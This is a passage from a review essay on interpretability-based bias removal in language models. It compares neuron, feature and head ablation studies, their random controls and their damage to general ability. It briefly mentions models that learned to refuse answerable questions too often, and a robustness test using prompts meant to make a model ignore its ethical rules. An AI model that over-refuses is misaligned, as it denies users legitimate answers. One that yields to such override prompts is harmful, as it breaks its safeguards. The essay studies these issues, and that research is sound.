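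The changes are even smaller than they look, because the model labeled each occupation only eight times. An occupation scores 1 if all eight answers give the same gender, and changing one of them lowers the score by 0.54, exactly the change for CEO and supervisor. With seven valid answers, one change lowers it by 0.59, exactly the change for cook. The 6.1% reduction could therefore come from three changed answers out of about 328. An ablation that changes so little would probably leave name recognition intact even if stereotypes and name recognition were completely entangled in the model.

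The race ablation had a much larger effect. Scores fell by 1.45 for sheriff and 1.27 for engineer, though they rose by 0.36 for janitor. Two other results make it less clear that the removed features were specific to demographics. Removing the education features reduced gender bias from 0.686 to 0.619, a larger reduction than from removing the features taken from gendered names. And the top features for names responded to things like dates, numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence, which it links to particular groups. A simpler explanation is that these features help the model write the strictly formatted list the task requires. A comparison with random features would help test this.

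The results also depended on the order of the answers. When the model had to write the label before the word, every race ablation increased race bias and made name recognition substantially worse. If separate components produced the original result, that separation did not hold when the order changed.

The best evidence that gender stereotypes can be separated from factual gender comes from a smaller check on Winogender. Shan and Mueller removed features found using the gender labels of occupations, then asked the model whom a pronoun referred to. On 240 sentences whose pronoun goes against the occupation's majority gender, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6%. Their other figures imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences with "he" or "she" fell only from about 87% to 85%. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from about 17 points to 5, and overall accuracy rose.

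This effect is much larger than three changed labels. However, the other three sets of features that Shan and Mueller tried worked nearly as well, including one that had slightly increased gender bias in the labeling task. The test also doesn't check whether the model still links "woman" to "she".

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies have no model in common. Shan and Mueller couldn't repeat their ablations on Llama because its available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the same ablations reduced gender bias by about 24% with no loss of accuracy on names, but that model's bias was low to begin with, at 0.115 on the same scale.

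The two studies also removed different units. Veloso and Schütze removed at most 50 neurons from the whole model, while Shan and Mueller removed 100 features in every layer. Features might separate functions that share neurons, in which case both studies could be right, but the amounts removed are not comparable either.

Another difference is that Veloso and Schütze measured probabilities, whereas Shan and Mueller counted final answers, which can hide damage because the count changes only if another answer overtakes the first. When Veloso and Schütze removed ten neurons from Llama, the factual answer still came first in 98.9% of prompts, so the ablation would look almost harmless by Shan and Mueller's standard. But the stereotyped answer also still came first in 77.5% of prompts, down from 78.8%. The damage became obvious only when they removed enough neurons to affect the stereotype substantially.

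Finally, the studies aim to preserve different kinds of knowledge. GKnow checks words such as "woman" and "sister", whose meaning includes gender. Shan and Mueller check first names, and it is debatable whether a name's gender is a fact.

### Is "Mary" a fact or an association?

Unlike "sister", the name "Mary" does not refer to a woman by definition. But parents often choose a name based on the child's gender, so a name is usually better evidence of a person's gender than an occupation is. The strength of this evidence varies. "Mary" is strong evidence that someone is a woman, "Robin" is weak evidence either way, and "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in English and a man's in Italian.

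Circuit researchers have generally treated names as factual. *Identifying a preliminary circuit for predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small* (Mathwin and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used first names to study how the model chooses pronouns. GKnow's 20 names come from that paper. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) studied feature vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that affect a chosen output, such as the preference for "she" over "he". Veloso and Schütze cite that study as earlier evidence of entanglement.

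Llama predicts pronouns better from names than from factual nouns. In GKnow, it gives "she" an average probability of 79% after a female name, but 55% after a noun such as "sister". A strong link between a word and a pronoun is therefore not evidence that gender is part of the word's meaning. Yet Llama's circuit for pronouns after names has an edge overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for gender words and 0.57 with the circuit for factual nouns, compared with 0.40 for stereotyped words. The model seems to process these names more like "woman" than like "nurse". But all 20 names are common and clearly gendered, such as "Lisa" and "David", so the result may not hold for an ambiguous name such as "Robin".

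This changes how to read Shan and Mueller's result. Their control tasks test associations between names and groups, which are even looser for race than for gender. Their experiments suggest that a model can lose some of its associations with occupations and keep its associations with names, but they don't show that it can lose a stereotype and still know what words mean. A researcher could treat names as a separate category, rank them by how often people with each name are women, and check whether a component's activity rises gradually along the ranking or jumps between clearly male and clearly female names.

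### Can bias be separated from legitimate gender at all?

One might object that the question rests on a false distinction between stereotypes and factual gender, since a language model learns both from patterns in text. If most nurses in the training text are women, "she" is an accurate guess about the next word. On this view, the model contains no separate "bias" to find, only associations that people approve or disapprove of.

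The benchmarks partly support this objection. GKnow classifies "maid" as a stereotyped occupation but "milkmaid" as factually female. Its list of stereotyped adjectives includes "feminine" and "masculine", which are explicitly about gender. Shan and Mueller's measure also involves a value judgment in the choice of baseline. If 90% of the people in an occupation are women and the model labels it female 90% of the time, its bias is 0.53 against an even split but 0 against employment data. They use an even split for gender and race but real data for education.

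The distinction between stereotypes and factual gender is useful even though some cases are unclear. A model that continues "The nurse finished his shift and said that" with "she" has probably let the stereotype override the text, which is an error even if most nurses are women. In "The woman said that", "she" follows from the text itself. Researchers can therefore ask whether they can stop stereotypes from overriding the text without damaging the model's use of factual gender, and they don't need to decide whether the association is accurate or fair.

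This section doesn't cover prompts such as "The nurse said that", where the text doesn't specify the nurse's gender. How often a model should answer "she" there depends on what people want from the model, which studying its circuits can't determine.

### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would apply both removal methods to the same model and the same prompts, and remove enough to make a clear difference to the stereotype:

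1. Choose a model with good sparse autoencoders, such as Gemma-2-9B. Test gender words, factual nouns, names and stereotyped occupations separately.
2. Find neurons and features for the stereotype by comparing each occupation with a neutral one, not with "man" or "woman".
3. Remove more and more of them until the logit difference in favor of the stereotyped pronoun has halved. Remove equal numbers of random neurons and features as a control.
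4. Measure how much the logit difference has fallen after "woman" and "sister", and whether the model makes fewer mistakes about male nurses.

The experiment should also try removal at different layers. If the model processes stereotypes and factual gender separately until the last steps, removal in early layers should be more selective than removal near the output. It would be worth running the same test on the overlap that Trinley and colleagues found between a stated pronoun and a stereotype.

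If halving the stereotype also halved the preference for "she" after "woman", whichever method and layer the researchers used, that would be strong evidence that stereotypes and factual gender are entangled. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a better choice of features might still separate them. Separability is easier to establish, because it takes only one method that halves the stereotype, does no more damage to factual gender than random removal, and works on new prompts and layouts.

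## What claims of bias removal can rest on

When researchers report that they have removed a bias from a language model, they may be making any of four claims:

1. The bias score fell on the prompts they used to find the responsible components.
2. It also fell on other kinds of prompts.
3. The model kept its legitimate abilities, such as writing sensible English and linking "woman" to "she".
4. Changing the chosen components lowered the bias more than changing the same number of random ones.

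Each claim can be true without the others. For example, an intervention might damage a model so badly that it chooses between sentences at random and scores 0.5 on CrowS-Pairs, which counts as unbiased. Only a test of its other abilities would expose the damage. Similarly, if removing any 30 attention heads lowered the bias score by a fifth, researchers who saw the same drop after removing 30 carefully chosen heads would have reduced the bias without locating it.

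Neither of the two ablation studies in the previous section fully supports a claim of bias removal. Removing Veloso and Schütze's chosen neurons had a much larger effect than removing random ones, but it also damaged the model's handling of factual gender. Shan and Mueller's model mostly kept its ability to recognize names, but they didn't compare removing their features with removing random ones.

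### Fine-tuning ten attention heads

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, a 2023 study of GPT-2 small, was an early attempt to go from finding components to fixing them. Its three search methods shared half of their top ten heads.

One of the three methods, DiffMask+, gives each of the model's 144 heads a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the head's output to replace with its output on the contrast prompt. Training adjusts the numbers to change the predicted pronoun as much as possible while masking few heads and leaving the model's other predictions alone. The researchers kept the ten heads with the highest values.

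They didn't remove these heads. They fine-tuned them on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and left the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they also fine-tuned ten random heads, the last four attention layers and the whole model:

| Fine-tuned part | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
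| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |

For the first three scores, 0.5 means no preference for the stereotype. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

The CrowS-Pairs result favors the chosen heads, since tuning random heads had no effect there. But the drop of 0.03 is small, equal to about eight of the original benchmark's 262 gender sentence pairs. On WinoBias, random heads did slightly better than the chosen ones, and neither change was statistically significant. Even on Professions, the dataset used to find the heads, the model still preferred the stereotyped pronoun 81% of the time.

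Fine-tuning raised perplexity by about 17% whether it was applied to the chosen heads or to random ones, so the increase seems to come from fine-tuning itself and not from anything special about the chosen heads. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar, fell from 0.80 to 0.78. The study offers weak support for all four claims, and its evidence that the chosen heads matter more than random ones depends mostly on CrowS-Pairs.

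### When damage lowers the bias score

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models for a different bias, the tendency of language models to write more positively about "us" than about "them". Combining 165 identities with four templates gave 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The bias score is the total probability of positive words among the most likely next words, minus the total for negative words.

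They ranked edges with edge attribution patching, then patched the top 1%, 5% or 10% with activations from contrast prompts. As a control, they patched equal numbers of random edges. They also tested the patched models on CoLA (judging grammar), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and WikiText-2 (predicting ordinary text). The table shows the results for 1% of edges, with the chosen edges first and the random edges second:

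| Model | Bias score | CoLA | HellaSwag | Rise in perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −3.2% / −1.6% | −9.3% / −13.0% | −7.0% / −5.5% | 440 / 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 large | −14.8% / −5.7% | −12.3% / −15.8% | −23.7% / −29.0% | 2,020 / 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | −26.4% / −6.3% | −18.2% / −16.4% | −64.2% / −65.6% | 6,256 / 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | −35.6% / −9.9% | −20.7% / −19.0% | −54.0% / −50.4% | 101,349 / 303,301 |

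The chosen edges lowered the bias score two to four times as much as random ones, which is good evidence that they influence the score. But this can't count as removing a bias, because random patching raised GPT-2 small's perplexity far above 50,257 per token, the perplexity of a model that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability.

As with the logit difference, damage alone can shrink this bias score, because positive and negative words both lose probability when a model's predictions become erratic. The score also doesn't subtract the result for "they" from the result for "we", so it could fall because the model became less positive about "us", even if the gap between the groups stayed the same.

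Prama and colleagues agree that this isn't selective debiasing, and they conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability. Their results don't support that conclusion by their own standard, under which entanglement would mean that patching the chosen edges does more damage than patching random ones. Across the four models, three patch sizes and three ability tests, random edges did more damage in 27 of 36 comparisons, including all 12 on WikiText-2. The losses show that patching this many edges breaks a model regardless of which edges are patched.

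They didn't test the patched models on other bias prompts, but they did test how stable the edges are by fine-tuning the models on the works of Shakespeare and repeating the search. In Llama-2, only 2% of the top 300 edges for "we" prompts stayed the same. A list of edges to patch could therefore become outdated when someone trains the model further.

### Finding a stereotype without changing it

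Perhaps a more precise intervention would do less damage. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, tried removing single neurons from GPT-2 small. StereoSet offers three words for each blank: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated. D'Souza scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the stereotypical word:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{anti-stereotype}}} + \frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{unrelated}}}\right)$$

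Here $a$ is the neuron's activation. Some scores were as high as about 708,000, but setting the top neurons to zero one at a time barely changed the likelihood of the stereotypical sentence. D'Souza tested 100 units from each of three parts of the model, and the average reduction was between 0.01% and 0.03%. The largest reduction was 0.71% in the results table but 2.38% in the text. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotypical sentence more likely.

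The scoring rule may be part of the reason. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 on the stereotypical word and 0.000001 on the other two scores 100,000, although its activation hardly changed. A neuron that goes from 1 to 5 scores only 5. The ranking could therefore favor neurons whose activation was close to zero on one of the other words.

In a second experiment, on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, D'Souza trained a separate classifier to recognize stereotypical sentences from the activations of the attention heads. The classifier was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the classifier's accuracy. Removing roughly the top 5% from its input reduced its accuracy to chance.

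Removing such neurons from the language models themselves had almost no effect. The share of StereoSet items on which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama. The models still preferred meaningful sentences to unrelated ones about as often as before, but an intervention that changes so little would probably leave other abilities intact anyway.

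D'Souza suggests that the models carry the stereotype along many redundant paths, so the remaining neurons make up for the missing ones. The classifier may instead have used information that the language model doesn't rely on. For GPT-2, a classifier given only the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, was also right 73% of the time. It may have learned only which words tend to appear in stereotypes.

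The study doesn't show that stereotypes are too spread out to remove. Veloso and Schütze changed Llama's answers considerably by removing only 50 neurons, chosen for their effect on those answers. A neuron that helps a classifier recognize a stereotype may not help the model produce it.

### Removing heads found with an injected stereotype

One difficulty in all this work is that a model may express a stereotype only occasionally, so there is little for a search to detect. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, get around this by first making the stereotype stronger. Their method works as follows:

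1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary, as a stand-in for an invented country.
2. Train only this token, on 500 short paragraphs in which people from the country show a stereotypical trait, such as always being late.
3. Ask the model matching questions about the invented country and a real one, and find the attention heads that push it towards the stereotypical answer about the invented country.
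4. Set the output of those heads to zero and test the model on real countries.

Another language model then rates how stereotypical each answer is, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (highly). Human annotators agreed with its rankings in 88% of the cases where they had a clear opinion.

To check whether the injected token helps, Islam and colleagues removed only the heads that the search found with the token and missed without it, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads:

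| Model | Intact | Random heads removed | Chosen heads removed | Share of the drop that random heads match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 77% |
| Llama-3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Gemma-9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 30% |

The chosen heads produced a larger drop than random heads in all five models, but random heads still produced at least 30% of that drop in each model and most of it in Llama-8B. Without the random-head control, a reader would attribute the whole drop to the chosen heads. The comparison excludes the heads that both searches found, so the full set of chosen heads might have a clearer advantage.

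The main results are more impressive, with ratings between 0.38 and 0.73 after head removal, but the models in these tests also received a prompt telling them to avoid stereotypes. In Llama-8B, the prompt alone lowered the rating from 1.49 to 0.83, and removing the heads as well lowered it only to 0.73. Removing the heads made a bigger difference in Gemma-9B, where the rating was 0.72 with the prompt alone and 0.40 with both.

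BiasGym also worked well on stereotypes that were not used in the search. On 66 sentences with stereotypes such as "Americans are overweight", the models' ratings fell from 0.35–0.51 to 0.03–0.15. The prompt alone lowered them to 0.09–0.24, so here too it probably caused much of the drop.

Islam and colleagues also applied the method beyond nationality, running it on one part of StereoSet and testing the result on CrowS-Pairs. In Mistral-7B, the preference for stereotypical gender sentences fell from 63.0% to 50.4%, a much larger change than in the GPT-2 study. However, they report neither a random-head control nor a language score for that experiment, and a badly damaged model would also score about 50%.

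They used MMLU to test general ability. Accuracy fell by up to five percentage points after they removed the heads, but it didn't fall when they instead used a steering method, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They conclude that stereotypes are separate from factual knowledge. MMLU is too broad to establish this, because few of its questions concern the nationalities in the stereotypes. A closer test would include questions about those nationalities, such as which languages people speak in Switzerland.

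### Strengthening neurons instead of removing them

A model can write a stereotype and still identify it as one when asked. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) therefore look for neurons that help the model recognize bias, and strengthen them. Their method, KnowBias, asks the model yes-or-no questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?" It finds the neurons that contribute most to the right answer, here "no", and multiplies their activations while the model runs. In Llama-3.2-3B, it doubles the activations of 384 neurons, about 0.17% of the total.

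The main results use neurons found with 45 questions. The table shows one StereoSet score for Llama-3.2-3B. The score combines sensible language with a lack of stereotypical preference, and 1 is ideal:

| StereoSet topic | Intact model | Random neurons doubled | Chosen neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.859 |
| Race | 0.749 | 0.760 | 0.808 |
| Religion | 0.620 | 0.676 | 0.720 |

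The gender result is some of the best evidence in these studies that the chosen components matter more than random ones. But for religion, random neurons account for more than half of the improvement. The results also vary between models. In Qwen-3-4B, KnowBias improved the gender score but slightly lowered the scores for race and religion.

Pan and colleagues also argue that the neurons transfer from one stereotype to another. To illustrate this, they found neurons with three questions about race and problem-solving, then applied them to three StereoSet items about crime, wealth and appearance. In each case the model became about equally likely to choose the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical continuation.

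In one of the three items, that change made the model more stereotypical. It had originally given a probability of 0.84 to a man taking food to a homeless shelter and 0.11 to him looking for a car to steal. Afterwards, both probabilities were 0.50. Most people wouldn't consider this an improvement, but it counts as one on a benchmark that defines fairness as an even split.

Three examples can't establish a general claim, but a larger experiment gives it some support. When Pan and colleagues selected neurons using only questions about race, doubling those neurons raised the gender score from 0.700 to 0.855, far more than doubling random neurons did. It also raised the religion score to 0.678, but doubling random neurons produced almost the same score. The neurons therefore seem to transfer from race to gender, while the increase in the religion score could come from doubling almost any neurons.

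KnowBias only moderately damages other abilities. On four tests of reasoning and common sense, Llama-3.2-3B improved on three and got worse on one. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B lost between 1.5 and 3.8 percentage points on every test. The paper's table flags only losses of at least 5% of the original score, so three losses of between 4.8% and 5.0% are not flagged.

### Refusing to answer can look like fairness

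Many bias tests reward a model for declining to answer. For example, one type of question in BBQ describes two people and asks which of them is good at math, without giving enough information to decide. The right answer is "Can't answer", so a model that always gave this answer would get a perfect score on these questions.

In *I CAN DEBIAS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for this by also using the BBQ questions that include the information needed to answer them. They looked for neurons in the attention layers that respond differently when a model gives a biased answer and when it avoids one. Switching off these neurons in Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 70.9% to 4.7%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers and the same kinds of weights reduced it only to 63.0%.

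This is a strong result against a well-matched control. But the neurons do more than keep answers unbiased. Switching them off also cut performance on other tasks, including the questions with enough information, by about a third on average across three models.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the neurons to make the models fairer, using both ambiguous and answerable questions. In an earlier trial without the answerable questions, the models had learned to refuse too often. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose to 97.2%, but tuning a similar number of neurons chosen only for their large weights raised it to 97.9%.

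On questions like those in training, the choice of neurons to tune hardly mattered. A difference appeared when the prompts included instructions designed to make the model ignore its ethical rules. Tuning the neurons chosen for their role in unbiased answers then gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for tuning the neurons with large weights. Tests on prompts unlike the training questions were therefore necessary to show any advantage for the targeted neurons.

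### Removing gender where it isn't needed

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from tasks in which a model has no reason to use gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could tell the two groups apart by either gender or job.

Marks and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the sparse autoencoder features that a classifier relies on, decides which ones are about gender, and sets them to zero. They applied it to a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies, and tested the result on biographies in which each job had as many men as women. The classifier became much better at identifying the job, and its answers depended much less on gender.

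The nurse prompts have the same ambiguity. SHIFT resolves it by having a person interpret the features, so it doesn't need counter-stereotypical examples to find them. Marks and colleagues still needed such examples to show that the method worked.

The experiment does well on new data and on recognizing jobs, the ability that matters for the task. But its goal is easier than removing a stereotype from a general-purpose model. A job classifier, unlike a model that writes text, can lose all its information about gender without harm, including its information about "woman" and "sister".

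Hiring is similar, because an applicant's race and gender shouldn't affect the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether directions found on simple prompts would still work in realistic hiring tasks. Telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but often failed once the prompts included details such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12%.

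"Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability" used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in models' activations that correlated with race and gender, then neutralized those directions while the models assessed job candidates. The gap between demographic groups stayed below 2.5% in every scenario, and the models mostly kept their performance. This is direct evidence that an intervention developed on simple prompts can work on more complicated ones. The neutralized directions may also carry legitimate information about gender, so the result doesn't settle whether a stereotype can be separated from factual information about gender.

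### Changing the training data

All these methods change a finished model. Another approach is to change the text that it learned from. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a general procedure for testing how training data affects a model's behavior:

1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behavior, such as WinoBias-style sentences that it resolves better when the pronoun fits the stereotype.
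2. Find the training documents that might be responsible, such as those that mention the professions in these items.
3. Edit the documents, here by swapping the gender of the pronouns.
4. Return to a saved copy of the model from before it saw the documents, and repeat that part of the training with the edited text.
5. Compare the result with the original model at the same point in training.

The two models differ only in the edited documents, so comparing them directly tests whether the pairing of professions and pronouns contributes to the bias. Researchers don't have to locate the stereotype inside the model first, but they need the training data and the saved copies, which few developers release, and enough computing power to repeat the training.

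Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that existing methods for finding relevant documents don't fully explain a model's abilities or biases. They say that in every one of their case studies, the behavior also has causes that their edits don't target. Pronoun swapping leaves first names and words such as "maternity" unchanged, and a model could also associate nurses with women through those.

Editing the data could also damage legitimate knowledge. If a document about Florence Nightingale kept her name but called her "he", the model would learn something false about a real person. Retraining on edited data therefore needs the same checks as removing components. The control would swap pronouns in an equal number of random documents, and the ability tests should include factual gender as well as general language.

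### What a removal paper should report

The failures in these studies suggest a short list of results that a paper should include:

- **The effect on the model's own output.** D'Souza found neurons that a classifier needed to recognize stereotypes, but removing them barely changed what the language model preferred.
- **Results on at least one dataset that the search didn't use.** Tuning ten heads in GPT-2 small lowered its CrowS-Pairs score but hardly changed its WinoBias score.
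- **A control with equal numbers of random components.** In Llama-8B, random heads matched 77% of the drop that BiasGym's chosen heads produced.
- **Separate results for each part of a combined method.** Much of BiasGym's improvement came from a prompt that told the model to avoid stereotypes.
- **The probability of each answer, before and after.** KnowBias moved one item closer to an even split by making the stereotypical answer more likely. Chandna and colleagues' score had a related flaw, because it ignored negative and female words.
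- **A test of general language ability on the same modified model.** In the "us versus them" study, the bias score fell while the models lost much of their ability to predict ordinary text.
- **Tests of the specific knowledge at risk.** Removing neurons from Llama weakened its use of factual gender, which a general test such as MMLU could easily miss.
- **Questions that the model should answer.** Zhang and colleagues' models learned to refuse too often when the training data contained only questions without an answer.
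- **The number of test items that changed.** The improvement on CrowS-Pairs came to about eight sentence pairs, and Shan and Mueller's reduction in gender bias could have come from three changed answers.
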